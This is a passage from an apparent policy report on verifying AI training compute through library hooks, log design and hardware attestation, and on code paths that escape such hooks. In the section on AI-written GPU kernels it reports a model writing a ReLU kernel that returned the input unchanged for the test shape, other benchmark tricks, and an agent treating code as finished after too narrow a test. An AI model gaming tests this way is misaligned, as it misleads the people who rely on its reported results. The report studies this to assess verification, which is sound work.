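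*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates the FLOPs in a forward pass as 2 × active parameters × tokens, which provides a simple check on this sum. Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each token. The example model has about 64 billion weights in its layers, which gives the same 1.06 × 10^15 FLOPs per sequence. A developer who declared the model's size and the number of training tokens would therefore be committing to a FLOP total that the log should match.

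The sum of logged FLOPs doesn't change when developers split the work. If eight accelerators each compute an eighth of a product, the log holds eight entries, each with an eighth of the FLOPs. But the sum may include work that the rule-makers didn't mean to count, such as repeating the forward pass to save memory, which adds a third to the total, and work lost in a crash. A hook in cuBLAS would also miss the attention core, which in this example adds another 6 × 10^23 FLOPs, and would undercount programs that record a series of calls once and then replay it.

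### The pattern that training leaves

A log of shapes can also help to separate training from inference. In training, the backward pass calculates gradients, the rates at which the model's error changes as each weight changes. For every forward product, the backward pass normally needs two more. One gives the gradient for the layer's input, which the previous layer needs for its own calculation, and the other gives the gradient for the weights:

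| Product | Matrices multiplied | Size of result | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward output | M × K by K × N | M × N | 2MNK |
| Input gradient | M × N by N × K | M × K | 2MNK |
| Weight gradient | K × M by M × N | K × N | 2MNK |

All three take the same amount of compute because they involve the same three sizes in a different order. They aren't adjacent in the log, because the forward products run from the first layer to the last before the backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. In the example above, the forward product and the weight gradient have identical sizes because the number of tokens happens to equal the model's width, but they would differ with 16,384 tokens.

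Inference produces only the forward products. M is also small during text generation, because each pass adds just one token to each sequence. Collective calls that sum gradients are further evidence of training, because they recur at every step and the amount of data grows with the number of weights. Zhou and colleagues found that kernels in distributed training follow highly regular patterns. Each GPU repeats the same sequence, and GPUs with the same role in the run execute identical sequences. The pattern should therefore be easy to find in a long pre-training run.

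Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model first generates answers, which is inference, and then trains on them according to their scores. For a model with P weights, generating a token takes about 2P FLOPs and training on it takes about 6P. If the developer trains on every answer, generation makes up a quarter of the compute. If the developer trains on only one answer in ten, generation makes up 77%, and most of the log looks like that of a chatbot serving customers. The two steps may also run on different machines, in which case some accelerators never compute a gradient even though all their work goes into a training run.

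Fine-tuning can also weaken the pattern. In low-rank fine-tuning, the developer freezes the large weight matrices and trains a pair of narrow ones beside each. The frozen matrices need no weight gradient, so each large forward multiplication has one counterpart with the same amount of arithmetic instead of two. The narrow matrices leave their own log entries, but these are small. With a narrow dimension of 16, they add about 0.2% to the operations in the example's forward multiplication. A developer who trains only the last few layers needs no backward pass through the earlier ones, so the log for those earlier layers looks the same as it would for inference.

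Some workloads also compute gradients without training a model. Researchers use gradients to find which words in a prompt influenced an answer, and this produces forward products and input gradients much like those of low-rank fine-tuning. Several groups have tested classifiers built on power draw and other telemetry, but there seems to be no published test of how well call shapes alone separate these cases. Until there is one, call shapes are good evidence of ordinary pre-training but weak evidence about other workloads.

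### How large the log would be

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs 10 GPU kernels per second and that a description of each takes 1 KB. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce 1 GB of descriptions per second, or 86 TB per day.

The estimate of 10 kernels per second is too low. The example multiplication is a large one, and an H100 running nothing else at peak speed would still get through 225 of them in a second. Measured rates are mostly higher again:

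| Workload | Kernels per accelerator per second | 100,000 accelerators at 1 KB per kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne's assumption | 10 | 1 GB/s |
| Training at Tencent, low end | 170 | 17 GB/s |
| Training at Tencent, high end | 1,700 | 170 GB/s |
| 7-billion-parameter model generating 50 tokens per second | 14,000 | 1,400 GB/s |

The Tencent rows use Zhou and colleagues' range of 10,000 to 100,000 kernel events per GPU per minute. The last row assumes a speed of 50 tokens per second and uses a count from *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) of about 283 launches per token generated by Qwen-2.5-7B. Mixture-of-experts models launch even more kernels per token. *TaxBreak* (2026) measured 9,305 launches per output token on an H100 for OLMoE-1B/7B, a small model of this type. A hook in a matrix library would record only some of these launches.

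A log that only has to count FLOPs needs much less than 1 KB per record, though. Three sizes, a format, a device number, a start time and a duration fit into about 40 bytes, which would cut every figure in the right-hand column by a factor of 25.

Summarizing repeated calls can make the log much smaller. ARGUS groups the kernels on each GPU by name and queue, sorts each group into clusters of similar duration, and keeps only the number of kernels, the median and the 99th percentile for each cluster. This shrinks the record from 10 MB to 2.7 KB per GPU per training step. At the 15 steps per minute that Zhou and colleagues assume, 100,000 accelerators would produce about 68 MB per second. A FLOP account could be smaller still, with one counter for each distinct shape. Since every layer is the same, the example model needs at most 12 counters for its multiplications by weights, and the total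 would still be exact. But the counters don't record the order and timing of the calls, which a verifier would need to look for the training pattern or compare the log with other measurements.

Petrie and Aarne wanted to trace how each piece of data came about. In a large cluster, this would require every device to store a description of the whole cluster's work. They were worried about the size of this description, rather than the size of each chip's own log. With a million accelerators, it would grow by 10 GB per second, faster than a solid-state drive can write. For FLOP counts, they propose a much smaller record.

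### Counting across accelerators without counting twice

Adding up the logs of a whole data centre would overstate the compute behind one model if the centre also did other work. O'Gara and colleagues note that developers can also spread one workload over several data centres or providers. Petrie and Aarne's scheme counts all the work that could have influenced a given piece of data, such as a finished set of weights.

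The scheme depends on a secure component, which they call the Interlock, through which all data enters and leaves the accelerator. It works as follows:

1. Each accelerator starts by switching off and on again, which clears its memory.
2. Its Interlock creates a new session ID and sets that session's FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the Interlock attaches its whole FLOP log, a list of session IDs with a count for each.
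4. The receiving Interlock adds any IDs that are new to it. For an ID already on its list, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The total for any piece of data is the sum of the list. Petrie and Aarne show why a single running total would count some operations twice. Accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. With a separate entry for each chip, A's list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, however often the data goes back and forth. Distributed databases use the same structure to count events on many servers.

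A list for a million sources takes about 30 MB, which is small next to the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange. But an accelerator may keep calculating while it sends data, so later work can influence data whose log has already been sent. The Interlock can deal with this by declaring some extra FLOPs in advance and stopping the transfer if the accelerator exceeds them.

The count includes everything that could have influenced the data, so one stray message between two unrelated jobs would merge their totals. It can also be too low because, as Petrie and Aarne mention, it may leave out work that no device passes on, such as failed attempts at writing reasoning examples for training. Such work could be a large share of the compute in reinforcement learning.

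Data from outside the cluster causes more trouble, because a developer could bring in the results of an earlier run and call them training data. The scheme therefore records a hash of everything that comes in. Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to clear this data:

- **Explanation.** An auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it, and certifies that humans produced it. The auditor's hash must match the one in the log.
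- **Delay.** The developer shows that the data already existed some time ago, for instance because its hash appears in a public blockchain. With a limit of 10^26 FLOPs per run and a delay of three months between runs, they calculate that it would take at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by restarting from saved weights. For runs going on at the same time, a delay of a few seconds might be enough.

Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation or a delay, as long as the log tracks the running total. Explaining the data is difficult in current practice because developers now train on a lot of text written by other models. An auditor can't certify that humans wrote this text, so the developer would have to count the FLOPs used to produce it, if someone had logged them, or wait out the delay.

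Library hooks could provide parts of this scheme. The matrix hook would supply each accelerator's own count, and a hook in NCCL could attach the list to outgoing data. But unlike the Interlock, NCCL doesn't sit on the only route in and out of the accelerator. Data that travelled by another route would arrive without its list, and the receiver would have to treat it as outside data.

### What a log would give away

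A call log describes the model in detail, although it contains no weights or text. The sizes of the multiplications give the width of the layers, the number of repetitions in each step gives the number of layers, and the final multiplication gives the vocabulary size. M shows how much text each device processes at once, the groups in collective calls show how the developer divided the model across devices, and the number of steps shows how long training lasted. A few seconds of the example log are enough to work out that the model has about 64 billion parameters. Many leading developers no longer publish these numbers.

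Timings can also reveal something about the data. When Tencent trained a model that handles images, the normal running time of the same computation varied by a factor of two to three in one job because the images had different shapes. On machines that serve customers, shapes and timings would show how busy the service was and roughly how long the prompts and answers were.

A log of shapes would give cloud companies more information about their customers' work than they normally have. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, found from interviews and published policies that providers already collect data on billing, power consumption, network traffic and sometimes how heavily each chip is working. By design, providers typically cannot inspect code, data or hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses for a model). The log would expose two of those hyperparameters,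 the width and number of layers.

A verifier could check many customers without the log. Heim and colleagues distinguish an empirical compute budget, measured from the hardware, from a theoretical one, which the provider calculates from the number of chips and the hours of access. A customer with 10,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most 7.7 × 10^25 operations in BF16, so no single run on those chips could have passed a threshold of 10^26. In FP8, an 8-bit format that doubles the chip's peak speed, the ceiling rises to 1.5 × 10^26, so the verifier can no longer rule out such a run from billing records alone. A log would be most useful in cases like this, where the ceiling is above the threshold but the actual total may be below it.

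Hashing each entry would hide very little. If the three sizes are multiples of 128 up to 65,536, there are only about 134 million combinations, and an ordinary computer could hash them all and compare the results with the log. The operator can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it. The hash then reveals nothing until the operator discloses the entry, but the hashes can't be added up to count FLOPs.

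Summarizing the log locally protects more of the developer's secrets. The machine that keeps the log could add up the entries and send out only a total for each run or each number format. An outsider would learn roughly what a reporting rule would require anyway, but would have to trust the software that did the adding. Petrie and Aarne also suggest keeping the full logs on site for use after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or releasing them to regulators after a delay, when the secrets are less valuable.

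Petrie and Aarne propose running improved classifiers over old logs, so that a developer who disguised a workload could never be sure the disguise would last. This would be impossible if only totals survived. An operator could keep the full log, export the totals, and at the end of each day publish a hash of that day's entries mixed with a secret random number. The operator could not then rewrite an entry months later without detection, although the hash would not prove that the entry was true when the operator made it.

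## Which code reaches the chip without those calls, and what does it cost to write?

Much ordinary machine learning code never calls cuBLAS or NCCL, usually because something else runs faster for the developer's model. NVIDIA supplies many of the alternatives itself, so a verifier couldn't treat their use as a sign of bad faith.

### GPU kernels from templates

cuBLAS offers a fixed menu of operations. Suppose a developer wants to multiply two matrices and apply an unusual function to each entry before writing the result to the GPU's main memory. If the menu lacks that combination, the developer needs a new GPU kernel. CUTLASS provides the parts of a matrix multiplication as C++ templates. The developer chooses the size of the tiles (the blocks in which the GPU works out the result), adds the extra function, and compiles the kernel into the program.

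Ready-made kernels also handle some matrix sizes inefficiently. *Stream-K* (Osama, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 384 × 384 result, divided into nine 128 × 128 tiles, on an imaginary GPU with four cores. The cores finish eight tiles in two rounds, then three sit idle while the fourth does the last tile, so the GPU reaches only 75% of its peak speed. To limit this waste, cuBLAS often includes more than twenty versions of a kernel for one function on one generation of chip, which helps explain why the library takes up hundreds of megabytes. Stream-K instead gives every core an equal share of the arithmetic, even where that splits a tile. Osama and colleagues built it in CUTLASS and tested it on an A100 with 32,824 combinations of sizes. It ran up to 6.7 times as fast as cuBLAS, with almost no slowdowns on problems limited by arithmetic.

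cuBLAS and CUTLASS also overlap. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) compares them in a physics simulation and reports that, on NVIDIA's GB200, cuBLAS launched CUTLASS kernels from the same families as the paper's own. On larger problems, their speeds were within 2% of each other. On the smallest, cuBLAS chose tiles that were too wide for the matrices, and a tailored CUTLASS kernel cut one multiplication from 179 to 91 microseconds. The simulation uses 64-bit arithmetic, so these gains may not carry over to language models. The overlap means that nearly the same GPU kernel can run with or without a hook logging it, depending on which host code launched it.

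### GPU kernels from compilers

A programmer using Triton describes the work on one tile in Python, and Triton compiles that description to machine code while the program runs. NVIDIA released a similar language, CuTile, in late 2025. *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Yadav, Zhao and Kumar, 2026) reports that a matrix multiplication took 53 lines in Triton, 22 in CuTile and one with cuBLAS.

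Many developers use Triton without writing Triton code, by turning on PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, with a single call. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the compiler merges neighbouring operations in the program's whole graph and generates Triton kernels that don't have to store the intermediate results. By default, it leaves large multiplications to cuBLAS. At a more thorough setting, it times Triton versions against the library's and keeps the faster one. XLA makes a similar choice for JAX programs.

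As a result, a cuBLAS hook's coverage can change when a developer alters the batch size or installs a new compiler version, even if the model stays the same. A verifier could not rely on a coverage figure measured months earlier.

### Fused attention

For each token, attention computes a score s for every token it may draw on, and returns an average of their value vectors v, weighted by e^s. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, a paper from NVIDIA, explain how FlashAttention does this without storing all the scores. It works through the tokens in blocks and keeps three running quantities: the highest score so far (m), the sum of the weights (l), and the weighted sum of the values (o). For each new block, the GPU kernel does the following:

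1. It computes the block's scores. Let m′ be the highest score seen so far, including these.
2. It multiplies l and o by e^(m − m′), which puts the old totals on the new scale.
3. For every token in the block, it adds e^(s − m′) to l and e^(s − m′) × v to o.

After the last block, the answer is o ÷ l. The program does the two matrix multiplications a piece at a time, in the first and third steps, so it can't do either one with a single cuBLAS call.

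Developers have little reason to return to library calls for attention. According to *AutoKernel* (2026), FlashAttention-3 reaches 85% of an H100's peak speed. *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that each generation of chip has needed a new implementation, and that FlashAttention-4, for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, is Python code that each machine compiles for itself. It also reports that FlashAttention-4 is generally slower than NVIDIA's cuDNN on longer sequences and on one kind of attention used for tables. Some attention therefore runs through a vendor library, where another hook could record it.

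### Launches that a program records once and replays

Launching a GPU kernel takes time on the host. In *MPK*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count 293 launches for each token that Qwen3-8B, a small language model, generates. On a B200, NVIDIA's successor to the H100, ordinary launches take 3.8 microseconds each, or 1.1 milliseconds per token.

CUDA graphs reduce this overhead. The program makes its calls once in a recording mode, while the runtime stores each kernel with its arguments and position in the sequence. Afterwards, one call submits the whole sequence. The overhead per kernel falls to 0.8 microseconds, or 0.2 milliseconds per token.

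cuBLAS takes part only in the recording. If a server records a sequence once and replays it 1,000 times, a hook in cuBLAS logs one multiplication for every 1,000 that the GPU performs.

This gap looks easier to close than the others. The runtime holds a list of everything in the graph and handles every replay, so a hook there could count the operations in the graph and multiply by the number of replays. Cheng and colleagues complain that graphs are largely static, because the program has to modify the graph or build a new one whenever the sizes change. This helps a verifier, because the sizes in each graph stay fixed until the runtime handles a change. The count would be wrong only for graphs that contain loops, a newer feature in which the device sets the number of repetitions.

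### One GPU kernel for a whole model

A GPU normally finishes one kernel before it starts the next in the same queue, so cores that finish early wait. A megakernel removes these waits by putting a model's whole forward pass into one long-running kernel. Engineers used to build megakernels by hand, one model at a time. Cheng and colleagues wrote a compiler, MPK, that generates them from PyTorch programs.

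MPK splits the 293 operations of Qwen3-8B into 13,867 small tasks, each of which runs on one core. A few cores track which tasks are ready and assign them to the rest. On an A100, this cut the time per token from 14.5 to 12.5 milliseconds. The chip needs about 10 milliseconds just to read the model's weights from memory, so little room for improvement remains. Across five models and three chip generations, MPK served a single request at 1.0 to 1.7 times the speed of the best existing system.

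The megakernel also admits new requests and begins each decoding step without the host. Generating a 1,024-token reply, the length used in these tests, ordinarily takes about 300,000 launches. With MPK, a hook in the CUDA runtime would record a single launch with no matrix sizes, and a hook in cuBLAS would record nothing.

The technique matters much less for training. A launch takes microseconds, while a large multiplication in training takes milliseconds, so avoiding launches saves little time. Cheng and colleagues tested only inference. Megakernels also need platform support. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) argues that they fit Apple's chips poorly, because Apple's public interface gives the cores no way to synchronize inside a kernel.

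### Communication that the device starts

In an ordinary NCCL program, the host requests every transfer between accelerators, so a hook in NCCL can log it. NVSHMEM, another NVIDIA library, lets a running GPU kernel read and write the memory of other GPUs directly. This suits mixture-of-experts models, in which the GPU determines each token's destination just before sending it. It also lets the kernel compute on some data while other data is still arriving.

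NCCL has since adopted the idea. *NCCL EP* (2026) describes the device interface in NCCL 2.28, which lets GPU kernels start transfers without the host. Inside a machine, a kernel can get the address of another GPU's memory and access it with ordinary load and store instructions. Between machines, it calls a function that runs on the GPU. According to *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025), applications such as PyTorch can use these functions to build their own communication patterns.

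A hook on the host side of NCCL would still record the set-up, including which GPUs form a group, but not the transfers or their sizes. If the code used NVSHMEM instead, the hook would record neither the set-up nor the transfers. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) adds that NVSHMEM uses one pool of memory for all the GPUs in an instance, so even a hook in NVSHMEM's own set-up would reveal less about which GPUs are working together. MPK converts a model's collective calls into NVSHMEM transfers inside the megakernel, so the host makes no separate request for communication.

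Few teams can write such code by hand. *CUCo* (2026) says that the industrial systems require deep expertise and are tied to particular layouts of machines and cables. It presents an AI agent that writes the code.

### Runtimes and drivers from outside NVIDIA

All the code described so far uses NVIDIA's CUDA runtime or its user-space driver, but a program can do without both. tinygrad, a small open-source framework meant to be simple and portable, has its own runtime for NVIDIA chips and sends work to them through NVIDIA's operating-system driver. Nouveau, an open-source driver for graphics on Linux, replaces the operating-system driver as well, although it still needs NVIDIA's signed firmware on recent chips.

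A hook anywhere in CUDA would miss work that arrives this way. Tencent's tracer would miss it too, because it relies on NVIDIA's profiling interface, which depends on the CUDA driver. But nobody appears to have published a large training run using either project. An operator attempting one would also have to supply fast matrix kernels and communication between machines, so for now this gap is mostly theoretical.

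### What each layer still sees

In the table below, "all" means that a hook at that layer would detect each operation every time it ran. "Part" means it would detect only some operations, or only the set-up or launch that contains them.

| Code | Framework (PyTorch, JAX) | cuBLAS and NCCL | CUDA runtime and user-space driver | Operating-system driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary library calls | All | All | All | Part |
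| CUTLASS kernels | Part | Nothing | All | Part |
| Compiler-generated kernels | Part | Part | All | Part |
| Fused attention | Part | Nothing | All | Part |
| Replayed CUDA graphs | Part | Part | All | Part |
| Megakernels | Part | Nothing | Part | Part |
| Device-started communication | Part | Part with NCCL, nothing with NVSHMEM | Part | Part |
| Independent runtime | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Part |
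| Independent runtime and operating-system driver | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The framework column has "part" for custom kernels because a PyTorch hook detects them only if the developer has registered them as PyTorch operators. The CUDA runtime column has fewer gaps than the library column, but someone who knows the kernel has to work out the matrix sizes from the arguments of each launch.

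### How much slower is the replacement?

Replacement code that runs at a fraction r of the original speed takes 1/r times as long, so code that is 10% slower needs about 11% more chip time for the same work. The whole run lengthens by a smaller percentage, because chips also spend time on other work. If the replaced code took a share f of the original time, the run's total time grows by a fraction f × (1/r − 1). In the training profile by Agarwal and colleagues, cuBLAS, FlashAttention and cuDNN together took 64% of the time, so replacing all three with code 10% slower would lengthen that run by about 7%.

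Yadav and colleagues measured r for four sizes of square matrix in BF16. The percentages are shares of cuBLAS's speed on the same chip, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second:

| Code | Lines | H100 NVL | B200 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS | 1 | 450–533 TFLOP/s | 1,518–1,672 TFLOP/s | 378–386 TFLOP/s |
| Triton | 53 | 76–98% | 62–70% | 92–101% |
| CuTile | 22 | Not supported | 52–63% | 69–79% |
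| Hand-written CUDA (WMMA) | 123 | 21–26% | 12–13% | 47–51% |

The B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 both belong to the Blackwell generation. On the H100, with matrices from LLaMA-7B's feed-forward network, Triton reached 91–98% of cuBLAS's speed, which an operator could accept. On the B200, it reached 59–66% with the same matrices, so the multiplications would take at least 50% longer. The plain CUDA version, at 123 lines, was four to eight times slower than cuBLAS on the H100 and the B200, which would make it too slow for a large run.

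Specialists do much better than these general tools. The evidence from *Stream-K* is old, but *Joule is FLOP* presents matrix kernels that beat the best choice in cuBLAS by an average of 6.6% on the H100 NVL, 4.3% on the B200 and 2.1% on the RTX PRO 6000. *EmuGEMM* (2026) reports 8-bit integer kernels that ran 1.1 times as fast as cuBLAS's on Hopper, the generation of the H100. These are the developers' own measurements, and small differences between kernels depend on test conditions. Still, the results suggest that a skilled team can replace cuBLAS on current chips without using more chip time.

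Even a penalty of 11% might not last. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations uses H100s at 40% of their peak speed and each chip costs $2 an hour. The run takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. Using 11% more chip time adds $15 million, which is enough to employ dozens of engineers for a year to make the code faster.

### AI-written GPU kernels

Skilled labour has been the main cost of replacing a library, and language models now do some of that work. But many of the reported gains are unreliable, and some supposed replacements still call the library.

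The standard test is KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which a model must rewrite a PyTorch program as faster CUDA code. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on it in May 2026, with five attempts at each problem. Under the usual rules, the best of them, GPT-5.5, produced code that averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. After two corrections, the average fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed.

The larger correction concerned the baseline, which used PyTorch's default setting for 32-bit numbers. That default doesn't use the tensor cores. Turning on TF32 runs 32-bit matrix multiplications on the tensor cores at slightly lower precision and can make them up to eight times as fast. In the original test, a generated program could therefore show a large gain just by calling cuBLAS with TF32 turned on. A hook in cuBLAS would have recorded that program in full.

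The other correction concerned the inputs, which were all numbers between 0 and 1. One problem was ReLU, a function that changes negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the shape used in the test. The kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues caught such kernels by also testing negated, enlarged and shrunken inputs. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write kernels for the Chinese GPU maker Moore Threads, lists other tricks, such as calling forbidden PyTorch operators or letting work finish after the timer has stopped.

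Some gains survived in BF16, where PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default. GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on chains of several operations by merging them, which moves work out of separate library calls whether or not the multiplication itself gets faster. PyTorch's compiler also merges operations, but the baseline did not use it.

Zhang and colleagues also did not let the models compile, test and revise their code. Systems that can do so have better reported results. *AutoKernel* reports that one of them, CUDA Agent, beat PyTorch's compiler on every problem in KernelBench's first two levels and on 92% of those in the third. This result is tentative until someone reproduces it with corrected tests. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* has somewhat firmer evidence because contest organisers ran the official evaluation. Its generated mixture-of-experts kernel ran 1.71 times as fast as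 the baseline from FlashInfer, an open-source library.

Matrix multiplication is a harder target. In *CUDA-L2*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write 16-bit matrix multiplication kernels for the A100. They compared these kernels with cuBLASLt, a version of cuBLAS that lets the caller try many algorithms and keep the fastest, on 1,000 combinations of matrix sizes. The generated kernels were faster on 793 of them, and 11.4% faster on average.

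One of their correctness tests multiplies random matrices of zeros and ones and requires the exact answer wherever it is below 2,048, the range in which a 16-bit number can represent every whole number. This catches a kernel that reads the wrong entries or skips some. It reveals little about rounding, because kernels that keep running totals in 16 bits or 32 bits get the same answer on these matrices, though they could differ on real data.

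The most ambitious attempts have focused on attention. Chen and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 work for seven days on attention code for the B200. It explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. Its code ran up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, each of which had taken experts months. The agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code, so the experiment shows how much work it takes to improve on public code. Starting from nothing would presumably have taken longer.

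*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) comes closest to testing whether an AI can do without vendor libraries. Its agent had to write attention kernels without CUTLASS, cuBLAS or cuDNN, and a test program inspected each compiled file to enforce the ban. The program also compared the outputs with those of a slower kernel and a 32-bit reference. On the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, the finished kernel was correct in all 182 scenarios and averaged 1.16 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. On the B200, it averaged 1.46 times the speed of FlashAttention-4 in the 124 scenarios that both could run. Compared with the fastest code available in each scenario, including cuDNN, it averaged 1.10 times the speed on the H200 and 1.07 times on the B200. On the B200, cuDNN was still faster at processing long prompts in ordinary formats.

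A person steered this agent with 162 short messages, most of them instructions, questions or approvals, and wrote no code. An earlier agent worked on the H200 task alone, with more documentation and tools, and stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3 after 62 hours and $660 in model fees. Each approach had only one run, so the comparison is weak evidence about steering, but it suggests that in mid-2026 a good result still required somebody who knew which measurements to ask for.

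### What still keeps people on the library

Most developers will keep calling cuBLAS because PyTorch does it for them. A team won't write even Triton's 53 lines to replace a multiplication that already works, and serious replacements are far longer. The two attention kernels from Oliaro and colleagues run to 13,800 lines, and MPK has about 96,000.

Replacements also cover fewer uses than the libraries. The attention kernels of Chen and colleagues and of Oliaro and colleagues perform only the forward pass, so nobody could train a model with them as they stand. On the H200, the kernel from Oliaro and colleagues runs at only 0.67 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 when processing prompts in FP8. The code from Su and colleagues handles only one number format, on a chip from 2020.

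Errors are a stronger deterrent. At one point, the agent that Oliaro and colleagues steered treated its code as finished after it passed all 40 tests. When asked whether the tests covered the way people use attention, the agent ran a fuller set, and the code failed 6 of 58, with some outputs wrong by a factor of almost 500. An error that large would probably ruin a training run quickly, but a small one might only make the model slightly worse, and the developer could use weeks of chip time before noticing.

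Code tuned for one chip can run slowly on another. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier findings that hand-tuned kernels lose 20–50% of their performance when moved to another architecture without retuning. In their own tests, one CuTile attention kernel ran at 2.5 times the speed of FlashAttention-2 on the B200 but at about half the speed of FlashAttention-2 on the RTX PRO 6000, although both are Blackwell chips. NVIDIA tunes its libraries for each new chip, so an operator who stops using them has to redo the tuning every generation or wait for someone else to do it.

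These costs would deter a company that occasionally fine-tunes a model, so a hook in cuBLAS would probably record most of its multiplications. They matter much less to the largest developers, who can spread them over far more chip time. A library hook's coverage is therefore likely to be lowest among the few operators whose runs approach a threshold of 10^26 operations. Later users can also avoid repeating the original work, because MPK and both of the attention kernels from Oliaro and colleagues are free to download.

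## What would turn a usage log into evidence that an outsider can trust?

Even if a hook caught every multiplication, the operator could edit the resulting log or write a fake one from scratch. The verifier needs to know which software wrote the log and whether the chips did any work that isn't in it. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas whose contents a processor can measure and certify to outsiders, help with the first question. NVIDIA has offered one on its data-centre GPUs since the H100, under the name confidential computing.

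### How an H100 proves what it is

NVIDIA publishes few details of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, open-source drivers and messages they intercepted on their own machine. The GPU works with a confidential virtual machine on the host, a virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's administrators can't read it. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV. Attestation then takes these steps:

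1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, each stage of its firmware has to pass a signature check before it can run. The chip combines its secret with hashes of the firmware to derive an attestation key.
3. The operating-system driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. On the H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from it to protect the data and commands that pass between them.
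4. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The GPU includes this number in its report, so the operator can't hand over an old one.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them.
6. The GPU sends the report, signed with the attestation key. It contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
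7. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference hashes for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch fails the GPU.

NVIDIA supplies the root certificate, the revocation service and the reference hashes, so this works only for a verifier who trusts NVIDIA, and a rival government might not.

A report that passes shows that a genuine H100 is running known firmware in a known configuration. The measurements Gu and colleagues describe don't include the GPU kernels that a program launches, so a chip that has trained a model all month should produce the same hashes as one that has sat idle. *VerifiableFL* (2024), a paper on training across several organisations' data, similarly criticises earlier training systems for using trusted execution environments to measure memory only once, at deployment, which gave only a static proof.

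Confidential mode also limits which software can send work to the GPU. Gu and colleagues assigned a whole GPU to one virtual machine. A firewall blocked the host from the protected part of the GPU's memory and most of its control registers. When they tried to read all 4.2 million register positions from the host, 99.78% returned zero. Work therefore had to come from software inside the virtual machine, which makes the virtual machine a good place for a log.

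### Putting the hook inside the measured software

Chip makers designed confidential computing for a customer who distrusts the company that runs the machines. But in usage attestation, the developer inside the virtual machine has the reason to falsify the record. With administrator rights, that developer could replace a hooked library as easily as on any other computer. The virtual machine therefore has to start from an image that the developer can use but not alter.

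A design for this could work as follows:

1. The operator and verifier agree on an image containing the operating system, the drivers and the hooked libraries, and record its hash.
2. The host processor measures the image as the virtual machine starts.
3. Software in the virtual machine creates a key pair for signing the log.
4. The host processor signs a report containing the image's hash, the verifier's random number and a hash of the log's public key. This ties the key to that image.
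5. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report, and the hook starts recording.

The log should be a hash chain, in which each new value depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ∥ entryₙ)

Here H is a hash function and ∥ joins two items end to end. Altering or deleting an entry changes every later value, so a signature on the latest value covers the whole history. An operator could still cut off the end of the log. To prevent this, the virtual machine would send the verifier a signed value every few minutes.

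Mithril Security, a start-up, has built part of such a system. Its tool AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component available on most servers, whose registers work like the chain above. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, each piece of boot software has its hash added to a register. AICert adds hashes of the base model and other inputs before training, and hashes of the outputs afterwards. The module then signs the register values.

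AICert's certificate also contains a compute figure, which the training library, Hugging Face's Transformers, estimates from the size of the model and the number of tokens processed. Mithril considers this more accurate than multiplying the chips' peak speed by the training time. That is probably true when the developer is honest, but the cruder calculation gives an upper limit on the compute used, whatever software the developer ran.

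Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* warns that an AICert certificate shows only that a specific piece of code ran on some data, and that someone else has to check what the code and data contain. AICert also assumes a trustworthy cloud provider, because the provider supplies a virtual version of the security module, so it gives little protection when the suspect owns the data centre. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert as a proof of concept that covers only fine-tuning and has had no outside audit. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists it as still under development in August 2025.

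EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute comes closer to a running record. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and a session key signs any code or data that the developer loads later. Hedera (2024) announced that the system would anchor its records on Hedera's public ledger, which should make them hard to rewrite. In the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, an EQTY speaker said that the overhead was 10% of the computing and that a manifest stores the details of the process but not the model or data. EQTY Lab (2025) has since announced a version for Blackwell GPUs.

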